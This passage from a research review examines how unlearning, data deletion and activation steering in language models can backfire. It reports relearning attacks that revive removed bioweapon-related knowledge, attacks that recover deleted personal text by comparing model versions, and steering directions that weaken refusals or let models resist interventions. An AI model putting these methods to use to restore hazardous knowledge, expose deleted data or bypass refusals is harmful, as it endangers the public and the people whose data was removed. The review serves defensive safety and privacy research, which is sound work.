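JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare models token by token. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the JSD always stays between zero and log 2, about 0.69. Its gradient is also small early in training. When the model gives the target word a probability of 1%, the gradient of the JSD has a size of about 0.05, compared with 1.98 for an ordinary KL loss. Training with the KL loss therefore changes the model drastically at the start, before the retain loss has anything to correct, and in Singh and colleagues'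 experiments the quality of the model's answers never fully recovered.

They tested JensUn on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, including the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas. The original Llama-3.2-3B model answered 76% of them correctly under their strict test. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model either on unrelated data or on the retain set, which covers the same five subjects but not the unlearned facts.

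| Method | Unlearning steps | Facts known after unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated data | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL loss | 200 | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| KL loss | 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 200 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
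| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

A developer who stopped JensUn at 200 steps would see a perfect score on the forget set and have no reason to continue. Yet fine-tuning on the retain set then brings back 23% of the facts, compared with only 3% after 400 steps. The shorter run still isn't worse than no unlearning, since 23% is well below the 76% without it. Doubling the number of steps made little difference for the other three methods, so training for longer is not a general solution.

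JensUn also held up when the fine-tuning data included part of the forget set. After 200 steps of training on two of the five subjects, the model could correctly state 5% of the facts about the other three, and after 1,000 steps it could state 15%. When Singh and colleagues made the model unlearn only the Salem witch trials and then retrained it on up to 10 of the 20 questions, it regained the answer to at most one of the others. Storing the weights at lower precision can revive knowledge after some other kinds of unlearning, but it did not do so here.

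These are good results for small models and narrow sets of facts. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters. On a harder task, forgetting ten famous people at once, a 3.8-billion-parameter model could still answer 16.3% of fill-in-the-blank questions before any relearning. The rise from 5% to 15% suggests that at least some of the historical knowledge was suppressed and would return with enough effort.

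### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. If this damage peaked partway through, stopping there would be worse than finishing or never starting. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant data in *RippleBench*. They took the subjects of the WMDP biology questions, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and generated more than 350,000 multiple-choice questions, ordered by how closely the article relates to the subject. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. For each method, they used eight copies of the model that other researchers had saved at successive points during unlearning.

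All eight methods hurt performance most on closely related topics, and generally less on distant ones. With RMU, accuracy on neighbouring topics fell steadily from one saved copy of the model to the next, while with ELM, which aims to erase whole concepts, it fell sharply at first and then partly recovered. The results for gradient difference also changed direction, but Rinberg and colleagues describe them in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one place they report an early fall followed by a partial recovery, and in another they say intermediate copies sometimes did better than later ones.

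ELM's results fit claim B if the harm is the loss of neighbouring knowledge. Stopping an ELM run early could leave the model with less harmless biology knowledge than letting it finish. However, Rinberg and colleagues describe this fall and partial recovery as happening near the unlearned subject, so the later copies may also have regained some of the knowledge the developer wanted to remove. RMU's results count against claim B, because each additional dose added to the damage. Nobody has repeated these runs to find out how much the curves vary.

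Relearning can also repair this kind of damage. Ataee and Triantafillou measured Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a small set of computer security questions that it was still supposed to be able to answer after unlearning. They found that Adaptive-RMU cut accuracy from 75% to 30%, and that relearning restored it to 75%.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that unlearned models did much better on topics closely related to the WMDP questions than on the questions themselves. This is a second reason to distrust a low score on the forget set, because even without fine-tuning, a model may have lost the answers to the tested questions but kept much of the related knowledge.

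### Can relearning leave a model more dangerous than before?

Incomplete unlearning adds no dangerous knowledge if relearning only returns a model to its baseline, but a few results appear to exceed that baseline. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions. Relearning brought the score to 69.0% after gradient ascent and to 66.7% after NPO, a gentler related method.

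This is weak evidence that unlearning made the model more capable. The five extra points equal one or two of about 29 questions. The researchers also reported the highest smoothed score from each relearning run, so chance variation would tend to raise the reported scores. Most importantly, they did not fine-tune the original model on the same data. The relearning run made 100 passes through related biology material, and the original model might have gained as much from that training. When they added sharpness-aware minimisation to the same two methods, the scores after relearning were 62.4% and 61.9%, both below the original model's score.

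Ataee and Triantafillou's larger tests give little sign that unlearning raises scores above the original model's. After relearning, the DPO model answered 45.3% of nearly 2,000 cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 44.2% for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. On Qwen3-32B, almost every method left the biology score one or two points above the original's 81.5% before relearning. But general knowledge scores rose by a similar amount, which suggests the gain came from a difference in how the researchers ran the models.

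So these studies give no good reason to think that partial unlearning adds to a model's knowledge, and claim A fails for measured knowledge. (Deletion can expose the deleted data to someone who sees the model before and after, but that is a separate problem.) Incomplete unlearning can, however, mislead people about how much knowledge a model retains. A company might keep a model behind a monitored service because it has too much knowledge of biological weapons, then unlearn the subject, see a score close to guessing, and publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the fine-tuning that Ataee and Triantafillou ran, and the company can't take the weights back.

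The knowledge may return even without an attacker. In Singh and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on data unrelated to the forgotten subjects raised the share of facts the gradient difference model could recall from 2% to 51%. A customer who adapts such a model to write product descriptions could restore the knowledge without knowing it had ever been there.

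## Unlearning that exposes the deleted data

Deleting a person's data from a model at their request can make the data easier to find, which is usually the opposite of what they wanted. Someone who kept a copy of the old model can compare it with the new one and work out what changed, which points to the deleted data. Deleting some people's data can also make it easier to tell whose data is still in the model.

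### How a perfect deletion can leak

Exact unlearning means retraining a model without the deleted data, so the new model doesn't depend on that data and fine-tuning can't recover it. Developers can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the training data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. To delete a record, they retrain only the model for that record's shard. More shards mean less retraining per deletion but more models to train and maintain, according to *SoK*, a survey of 187 works on keeping data out of models and removing it afterwards (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

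Even a perfect deletion can reveal the deleted data. In an invented example, a firm publishes the average salary of its ten employees, €50,000. One of them leaves and asks the firm to remove their salary, so it publishes a new average of €48,000 for the other nine. The new average doesn't depend on the salary of the person who left. But the ten earned €500,000 in total and the nine earn €432,000, so anyone with both averages can work out that the missing salary is €68,000. Nobody could have done this from the first average alone. A model's weights are much harder to interpret than an average, but they too are computed from the training data, and removing a record changes them.

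The simplest thing an attacker can try to learn is whether a particular record was in the training data. In this attack, called membership inference, the attacker guesses from the model's response to the record, since models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Membership can itself be sensitive, because a person whose record helped to train a model of cancer patients probably has cancer. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that membership inference can also be a first step towards other inferences.

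An attacker with access to two versions of a model can try to sort records into deleted, retained and never used. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that does this using only the models' outputs. Against fully retrained image classifiers, it sorted between 59% and 93% of records correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 33% for random guessing.

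### Recovering deleted text

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), tried to recover the deleted text itself. They assume the attacker has the model's weights from before and after the deletion, or the probabilities that both versions give to each possible next word. This is realistic for open models, because people keep old copies. It could also happen with an online service if the attacker had saved its outputs before the deletion. The attacker must also already know part of each deleted text, usually the first half.

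The attack is based on the idea that a continuation probably resembles the deleted text if the earlier model assigns it a much higher probability than the later model does. The researchers fine-tuned two open language models on each dataset, then started again from the original models and repeated the fine-tuning without 10% of the data. The table gives the share of deleted texts that each approach recovered in full.

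| Deleted data | Model | Later version alone | Earlier version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news articles | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies of invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biographies of invented authors | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
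| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

In another test, on invented patient notes, an attacker could recover 14% of the deleted notes from the earlier version alone and 21% from the two versions together. The attacker might start with only a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit.

Deletion worked very well against anyone who had only the later version. It did harm only where an attacker had both, so whether it was worse than doing nothing depends on how many attackers kept the old one. Suppose that without the deletion every attacker would use the earlier version, and that after it a share s of them have both versions while the rest have only the later one. Deletion then exposes more text overall if

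s > (e − l) / (b − l)

where e, l and b are the recovery rates with the earlier version, the later version and both. For Phi-1.5 and the biology papers, this threshold is 33%. For Llama2-7B and the news articles, it is 87%. A company that withdraws a little-used model is probably below these thresholds, but the maker of a popular open model may not be.

Above the threshold, deletion raises measured harm, which satisfies claim A. The dose could not have been larger, because retraining had already removed all influence of the deleted texts from the fine-tuning. The harm came from making two versions available, and a developer who removed the same texts before the first release would have avoided it. Changing the amount of deleted data made little difference to Wu and colleagues' results. In Fu and colleagues' tests, more thorough deletion could even help the attacker. Their attack generally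 worked better after exact unlearning than after approximate unlearning, which can leave traces of the deleted data in the new model and so make the two versions harder to tell apart.

### Exposing the people who stay

Deletion can also affect people who never asked for it. For *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues trained 200,000 small image classifiers on random halves of 50,000 photographs to measure how easily an attacker could tell which photographs a model had trained on. The most exposed photographs were generally outliers, such as unusual or mislabelled pictures. The researchers removed the 5,000 most exposed, retrained, and repeated the attack on the rest.

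The researchers set the attack so strictly that it wrongly flagged only one unused photograph in 10,000. Before the removal, it identified 1.5% of all training photographs, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would stay. After the removal, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000. If each photograph were a person, an attacker could identify about 750 people before the removal and 270 after. Among those who stayed, the number would rise from about 45 to 270. The removal therefore helped the group as a whole but caused harm elsewhere, by exposing people who had been fairly safe.

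Carlini and colleagues named this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another. They ruled out chance, duplicate photographs and the smaller size of the dataset as causes. Removing 5,000 random photographs barely changed the attack's success. Their explanation is that outliers hide similar outliers, so an unusual photograph stands out more once even more unusual ones like it are removed. Among photographs without duplicates, the attack's accuracy on the ten whose exposure rose most went from 71% to 90%. Removing 25 carefully chosen photographs for each of the ten produced more than half of that rise. Someone who controlled the right records could therefore request the deletion of those records to expose a particular person.

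The effect also undermines privacy tests, because a record that looks safe today may become exposed when other people delete theirs. Draft European guidelines from July 2026, which Brännvall and colleagues analyse, treat data as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every individual. To meet that standard, a developer would need to repeat the tests after deletions.

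Later studies disagree about how much a retrained model exposes the retained records when the attacker has no earlier version of the model. Fu and colleagues report a large effect. Across four image datasets, an attack correctly flagged 72–82% of the retained records as training data before retraining and 83–91% afterward. These figures leave out false alarms, so an attack that flagged every record would score 100%.

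Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, used a fairer test, with equal numbers of retained and unseen images. After they deleted 5% of the training data and retrained, attacks on the new model alone were at most 1.6 percentage points more accurate than attacks on the old one. Attacks that used both models were 9 to 13 points more accurate. They say this is because retraining hardly changes a model's confidence about images it trained on both times but shifts its confidence about unseen images.

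That might happen even if the developer retrained without deleting anything, since two training runs rarely produce identical models. Xue and colleagues don't report such a control. Their attack worked about as well when they deleted 10% of the data as when they deleted 5%, which also suggests that much of the exposure comes from having two versions of the model.

*Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) tested sharded retraining with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data deleted, in up to ten rounds. Membership inference succeeded about as often afterwards as before, with small increases only at the heaviest deletion. Together with the results for random removals in the onion study, this suggests that ordinary deletions do little harm to people whose data remains, as long as nobody can compare the model before and after deletion and the deleted records aren't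 mainly outliers.

Approximate methods can also put the retained data at risk, because many of them fine-tune the model further on that data, which makes the model fit it more closely. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that several such methods increased the exposure of a significant fraction of retained records.

### Light and heavy unlearning

The experiments in Zhang and colleagues' survey come closer to a true dose effect. They concern images that their owners had protected by adding faint noise, so that models would learn little from them. The researchers trained classifiers on classes in which 90% of the images were protected and 10% were not. They then tried to unlearn the protected images by fine-tuning on the rest of the data, at a low or a high learning rate, and measured how often an attacker would flag the clean originals of the protected images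 as training data.

Across three kinds of protective noise, with eight classes for each, light fine-tuning raised this rate in 21 of 24 cases, by up to 5.4 percentage points. Heavy fine-tuning lowered it in 14 cases and damaged the model too badly to test in the other 10. In one typical class, the rate was 80.4% before unlearning, 84.3% after light fine-tuning and 40.8% after heavy fine-tuning.

This looks like claim B, with an intermediate dose doing the most harm, but the attack also flagged 77.4% of the originals in a model retrained without the protected images, and that model had been trained on neither version of them. The attack seems to respond largely to a model's confidence about an image, whether or not the image was in the training data. Heavy fine-tuning also cut the classifier's accuracy on new images from 81.6% to 70.1%, so the lower rate may partly reflect a worse model instead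 of better privacy.

Another method estimates how the unwanted data influenced the weights and tries to reverse that influence. It sometimes did more harm at the higher dose. When the researchers used it to remove one whole class of protected images, the rate rose from 59.7% to 62.1% at the low dose and to 73.8% at the high dose.

Unlearning also backfired in a language model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on tasks such as sentiment analysis, using text altered to be hard to learn from, and then tried to make it forget three of the tasks. On one of them, accuracy rose from 76.1% to about 80% with all three approximate unlearning methods, whereas a model retrained without that task scored 66.1%. Accuracy also rose on a second task, but the retrained model did as well as the original on it, so accuracy on that task is a weak measure of forgetting.

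### Defences and their costs

The simplest way to keep a comparison of the old and new models from exposing sensitive data is to leave that data out of the first release. Developers can't recall weights once they have published them. A company that keeps its model behind an online service can retire the old version, although users may have saved its answers.

The company can also make the answers less informative or change how it trains the model. Fu and colleagues tested both approaches on a small image classifier, with retraining as the unlearning method. Their attack again had to classify records as deleted, retained or never used.

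| Defence | Records sorted correctly | Classifier's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Return only the predicted label, without probabilities | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training, usually by adding random noise. For any set S of possible models, and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, it requires

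P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where δ is a small allowance. A lower ε means stronger protection. With ε = 2, and leaving δ aside, one person's data can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely.

The guarantee still holds when an attacker compares two versions, but it is weaker for people whose data the developer kept. If the developer deleted someone's data before retraining, that data affected only the first version, so the person's limit remains ε. For people whose data was used in both versions, the limit rises to 2ε. Each further version adds another ε, so frequent retraining gradually weakens their protection.

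In Xue and colleagues' tests, differential privacy reduced their attack's success rate to roughly chance, but the classifiers lost between 33 and 43 percentage points of accuracy. In *CRFU*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that loses less accuracy, which trains the model to keep as little detail about each input as it can while still predicting the right label. They report about 200% better protection against attacks that reconstruct deleted images, with a 1.5% loss of accuracy. That result is for handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, and the loss may be greater on harder tasks.

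For language models, Wu and colleagues tried to blur the comparison by adding unrelated text when they retrained. Using ten times as much of it as deleted text more than doubled the computation needed for training but reduced the attack's success only slightly. Adding noise to the training updates worked better. But enough noise to reduce the attack's success to about what an attacker could achieve with the earlier version alone also left the model performing barely better on the retained data than before any fine-tuning.

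## Steering a model's activations too weakly

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights, so developers can turn it up, down or off at any time. They may prefer a low strength because strong steering can make a model incoherent. In theory, weak steering can make an unwanted response more common even when stronger steering would make it rare. Experiments show little sign of this with steering meant to make a model safer. Steering often weakened models' refusals as a side effect, but this mostly got worse as the strength increased, so stronger steering would not have helped.

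### How steering works

A language model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers for each token, which the model updates at every layer. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible lists. To find a direction for refusal, a developer can run the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector v. While the model runs, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

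h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. If the activations h are (3, 1) and the steering vector v is (−1, 2), a strength of 0.5 gives (2.5, 2) and a strength of 2 gives (1, 5). A negative strength pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Vectors and activations differ in size between models, so a strength of 1 may have a small effect in one model and a drastic effect in another unless researchers rescale the strength.

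### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how the probability of each next token changes with α. They studied a simplified language model in which each prompt can have whatever activations suit it best, and a single linear step turns activations into token scores. They divided the vocabulary into separate concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, and let each prompt contain tokens from only one concept. They also assumed that a token has the same probability after every prompt from its own concept and a single lower probability after all other prompts, and that the model has learned these probabilities exactly.

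The effect of steering on a token z depends on its log-odds M(z), which measure how much likelier z is after the positive examples used to build the vector than after the negative ones:

M(z) = average log p(z | positive prompt) − average log p(z | negative prompt)

If p₀(z) is the token's probability without steering, its probability at strength α is

p(z) = p₀(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(w) e^(αM(w))

where the sum runs over all tokens w. As α increases, log p(z) changes at the rate M(z) − A(α), where A(α) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token therefore gains probability while its log-odds are above the average and loses it once they are below. Steering also raises the average, because it keeps moving probability to tokens with high log-odds. Eventually the average overtakes every token except those with the highest log-odds.

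In the reasoning behind the paper's Theorem 3.3, most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall as the steering strength α goes from very negative to very positive. The exceptions are tokens with the highest log-odds, whose probabilities only rise, and those with the lowest, whose probabilities only fall. Off-target tokens, those outside the concept the developer is steering towards, peak at a lower α than target tokens because their log-odds are lower.

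However, an off-target token's probability may peak at a negative steering strength. Any steering in the intended direction then lowers it, as happens to the off-target tokens in the paper's illustration. Weak steering makes an off-target token more likely only if its log-odds start above the average for that prompt. This can happen when the model's usual response is even further from the target.

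Two other theorems in the paper support weak steering. The target concept as a whole always becomes more likely as the steering strength α increases, so even a little steering helps. When α is small, the damage to the model's general predictions is proportional to α². Halving a small α therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter, but the benefit only to about half.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tested eleven real language models. When they steered the models towards concepts such as "evil", most of the related words they tracked became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept becoming more likely. The concept itself mostly appeared more often as the strength rose, although the output sometimes became mostly punctuation. Off-target words rose and then fell at negative strengths, which steer away from the concept, so the tests are not evidence that weak steering in the intended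 direction makes such words more common.

### An example with three responses

The formula allows the probability of an unwanted response to peak at a positive steering strength. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request by complying, half-complying (giving only part of the instructions) or refusing. Without steering, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a steering vector for refusal gives the three responses log-odds of 0, 1 and 2. These numbers are invented to illustrate the shape of the curve, not measured from a real model. The example also treats each whole response as a single token.

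| Strength α | Comply | Half-comply | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1.32 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Below 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Half-compliance starts at 0.25, rises to about 0.40 near α = 1.32, returns to 0.25 near α = 2.64, and falls to about 0.08 at α = 4, where refusal reaches 0.91. For a tester who counts only half-compliance, this fits claim B, that the worst dose lies between zero and full.

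Total harm follows a different curve, because full compliance falls from the start. If each full answer counts as one unit of harm and each half-answer as half a unit, expected harm drops from 0.825 without steering to 0.50 at α = 1.32, where half-compliance is most common. Weak steering would increase total harm only if half-answers were at least about 1.5 times as harmful as full ones. That is conceivable, since instructions for a dangerous procedure might be more harmful without their safety precautions. But even if half-answers were twice as harmful, expected harm would rise by less than 2%, from 1.20 to about 1.22, before falling.

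### Models that correct their own answers

Steering might also work less well at some strengths because the model corrects itself partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this effect endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They took their steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. They asked five models 38 how-to questions while steering them towards an unrelated concept.

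In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, stopped to admit a mistake, and started again with a much better explanation. It successfully corrected itself in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials.

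A separate sweep tested Llama-3.3-70B at ten steering strengths, centred on the strength at which its first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. The share of answers with a successful correction peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the centre. At lower strengths the answers had less to correct, and at higher strengths they broke down into repetition. The peak is lower than the 3.8% in the main experiment because the sweep used the same strength for every concept instead of tuning it to each one. There were only about 226 answers at each strength, so 1.0% is roughly two answers and the exact position of the peak is very uncertain.

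This steering was meant to distract the model, not to make it safer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering, so the same resistance might undo a safety intervention. If so, medium-strength steering could work less well than somewhat weaker steering. But undoing part of a benefit doesn't make the model worse than it was without steering, so this would not by itself establish claim A, that some dose does more harm than none.

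The effect also seems to depend mostly on the text the model has already written. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it tried to correct itself 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% when they steered it. So steering may both push the model off-topic and make it less likely to correct itself. Instructing the model to get back on track after drifting off-topic raised successful corrections under steering from 3.8% to 14.8%. A developer who combined such an instruction with safety steering might weaken the steering without realising it.

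### Steering that weakens refusals

Steering can make a model less safe even when the steering vector has nothing to do with safety. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) sent 100 harmful requests to several open models, which refused all of them without steering. They then steered the models in 1,000 random directions, at strengths chosen to leave general ability mostly intact. With this steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%.

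Directions for harmless concepts had a similar effect. Of 1,000 such directions for Llama-3.1-8B, 817 made it comply with at least one harmful request. One direction that made the model answer in Portuguese also made it comply with a request it had refused. A direction that made the model comply with one harmful request often didn't work on others, so developers can't easily make a list of directions to avoid.

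Some steering vectors weaken refusals because they partly oppose the direction inside a model associated with refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors for nine behaviours on six models. They compared each vector with a refusal direction, calculated by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Under one simple attack, the overlap between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the attack success rate, in every model but the smallest. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that opposed the refusal direction and less often with vectors that reinforced it, though at least one reinforcing vector also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

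Steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42% with no attack added to the harmful requests. When steering was combined with a simple attack, the rate reached 80%. The jump to 42% was unusual, since steering without an attack typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points.

Overlap with the refusal direction can explain only part of steering's effect on attack success. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from their vectors, the average effect shrank by only 15–25% in the five larger models. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the harmless features that disrupted refusals. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may turn a disturbance in one direction into a change in another.

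Developers could cause this kind of damage while trying to make a model more useful. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of steering that a company might want, one to reduce needless refusals and one to make answers follow JSON, a standard data format. They built both steering vectors from harmless examples. The first vector reduced needless refusals, but it also raised the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from 2% to 38.5% for Llama-3-8B. The JSON vector raised the rate from 0% to 11.5% for Llama-2-7B, although it was meant to change only the format of answers.

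Both kinds of steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, which determine whether it refuses. Steering against needless refusals therefore also helped attackers who rewrite a request until the model complies. This steering raised the success rate of one such attack against Llama-2-7B from 77% to 95%.

### Where the damage peaks

These results satisfy claim A, but some of the studies provide little evidence on claim B. Xiong and colleagues tried five strengths on one model to choose a setting, measuring only refusals and answer quality. They then ran their attacks with the steering against needless refusals at a single strength, about 1.3, which gives only a two-point comparison. The JSON method set its strength automatically.

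Li and colleagues tested steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5 in steps of 0.5. They reported that attack success rose by up to 57 percentage points and fell by up to 50. To relate these changes to the refusal direction, they summarised each vector by the difference in attack success between the two ends of the range, which can't detect a peak at intermediate strengths.

Korznikov and colleagues found one model, Falcon3-7B, that complied most often at an intermediate steering strength. They tested a single harmful request at eight strengths, with 1,000 random directions at each, and set the strength as a multiple of the model's average activation size. Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 0.75, in 3% of trials. It fell at higher strengths because the model wrote nonsense, which the judge counted as safe. The peak therefore resembles claim B, but turning up the strength would remove the harm only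 by making the model useless. Llama-3.1-8B complied most often at 2.0, the highest strength tested, in 18% of trials.

The most informative sweep is in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), which steered three models towards or away from corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. It measured attack success on direct harmful requests and under six kinds of attack. The table shows the change in attack success, in percentage points relative to no steering, averaged over the three behaviours and seven tests.

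| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −11.5 | −5.7 | +9.0 |
| −1.0 | −7.6 | −5.0 | +3.4 |
| −0.5 | −4.1 | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +5.2 | +8.2 | +2.0 |
| +1.0 | +10.5 | +17.8 | +11.0 |
| +1.5 | +14.2 | +25.6 | +23.9 |

On average, attack success was higher at +0.5 than with no steering. In all 21 combinations of model and test, it rose further at +1.0 and again at +1.5. A developer who noticed the damage at +0.5 and increased the strength would have made it worse. The sweep doesn't rule out a small peak in attack success between 0 and +0.5, or a decline beyond +1.5, where the model might become incoherent.

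Developers might steer a model towards corrigibility for safety, because a more corrigible model would be less likely to resist being changed or shut down. In these results, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards corrigibility at a strength of 1 made it more corrigible, but also raised average attack success by 18 percentage points.

### When steering works in reverse

Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Daniel Tan and colleagues, who found that some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector for a behaviour produced less of it. Many other behaviours didn't respond reliably at any layer or strength they tried.

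The simplified model behind Theorem 3.3 rules this out, because its positive and negative examples differ only in the concept. Real examples can differ in other ways. For instance, if the refused prompts used to build a vector are longer than the answered ones, the vector will partly represent length. Tan and colleagues found that such accidental patterns substantially influenced the effect of steering on individual prompts.

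Steering can raise a model's average refusal rate while making it less likely to refuse some harmful prompts. Suppose it raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 80% of harmful prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The average rises by 4 points, so the steering looks mildly helpful, but the model is now more likely to comply with a fifth of the prompts. If the refusal rate on those prompts keeps falling as the steering gets stronger, the developer would need to use a different vector or leave those prompts unsteered.

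Reversing the sign of the vector does not always solve the problem either. On average in Li and Kasneci's tests, steering away from the three behaviours made both Qwen models safer, but steering Llama-3.1-8B in either direction made it less safe.

Too much steering can also reduce the behaviour a developer wants. Bas and Novak steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, the behaviours became more pronounced at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. This is over-application, since an intermediate strength works best. This result differs from Theorem 3.6 in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' paper, which predicts that a target concept only gains probability. The theorem describes the next token in an idealised model, whereas Bas and Novak had a judge score complete answers.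 An incoherent answer may barely express the trait.

### Making stronger steering safer

Developers who steer a model towards refusal have a good reason to keep the strength low, since a fixed vector pushes harmless requests towards refusal too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to avoid this by calculating a different push for each prompt:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix that turns the activations h into a steering vector. The researchers choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. Doubling λ then steers the model twice as strongly on harmful prompts but barely affects it on harmless ones.

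To do this, the researchers look for directions in which the activations of harmless prompts have almost no component. Suppose these activations are lists such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), always with zero in the third place, while a harmful prompt gives (2, 1, 4). A matrix that acts only on the third number will give zero for the harmless prompts and a nonzero result for the harmful one. In a real model, they find such directions from a large sample of harmless prompts, then fit Δ to a set of harmful ones.

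Sheng and colleagues report that activations on harmless prompts stayed largely unchanged as they raised the steering strength. Their method also induced more refusals than earlier steering methods across a range of attacks, while largely preserving the model's usefulness. This weakens the case for settling for a low strength. However, the protection depends on the sample of harmless prompts, because a harmless request unlike any in the sample might use the directions assumed to be empty. Higher strengths would then push the model harder towards refusing that request.

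When steering has some other purpose, developers can try to remove the part of the vector that weakens refusals. Li and Kasneci propose a method called CAST, which learns a single direction r̂ of length one and subtracts it from the steering vector:

v* = v − (v · r̂) r̂

The dot product v · r̂ measures how much of v lies along r̂. Training chooses r̂ so that the corrected vector restores refusals of harmful requests. The corrected vector must also have nearly the same effect on the target behaviour as the original, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

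The comparison at a strength of 1 shows how much this improves on removing the standard refusal direction. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the same three behaviours and seven tests.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
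| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

CAST also worked at strengths not used in training. At strengths between −1.5 and +1.5, the corrected vectors raised average attack success by at most 4.6 percentage points in each of the seven tests. Their effect on the target behaviours, averaged by model, was 88% to 113% of the original. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

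Without the two limits, the corrected corrigibility vector slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate compared with no steering, but it raised false refusals by 50 percentage points and made the model less corrigible than before.

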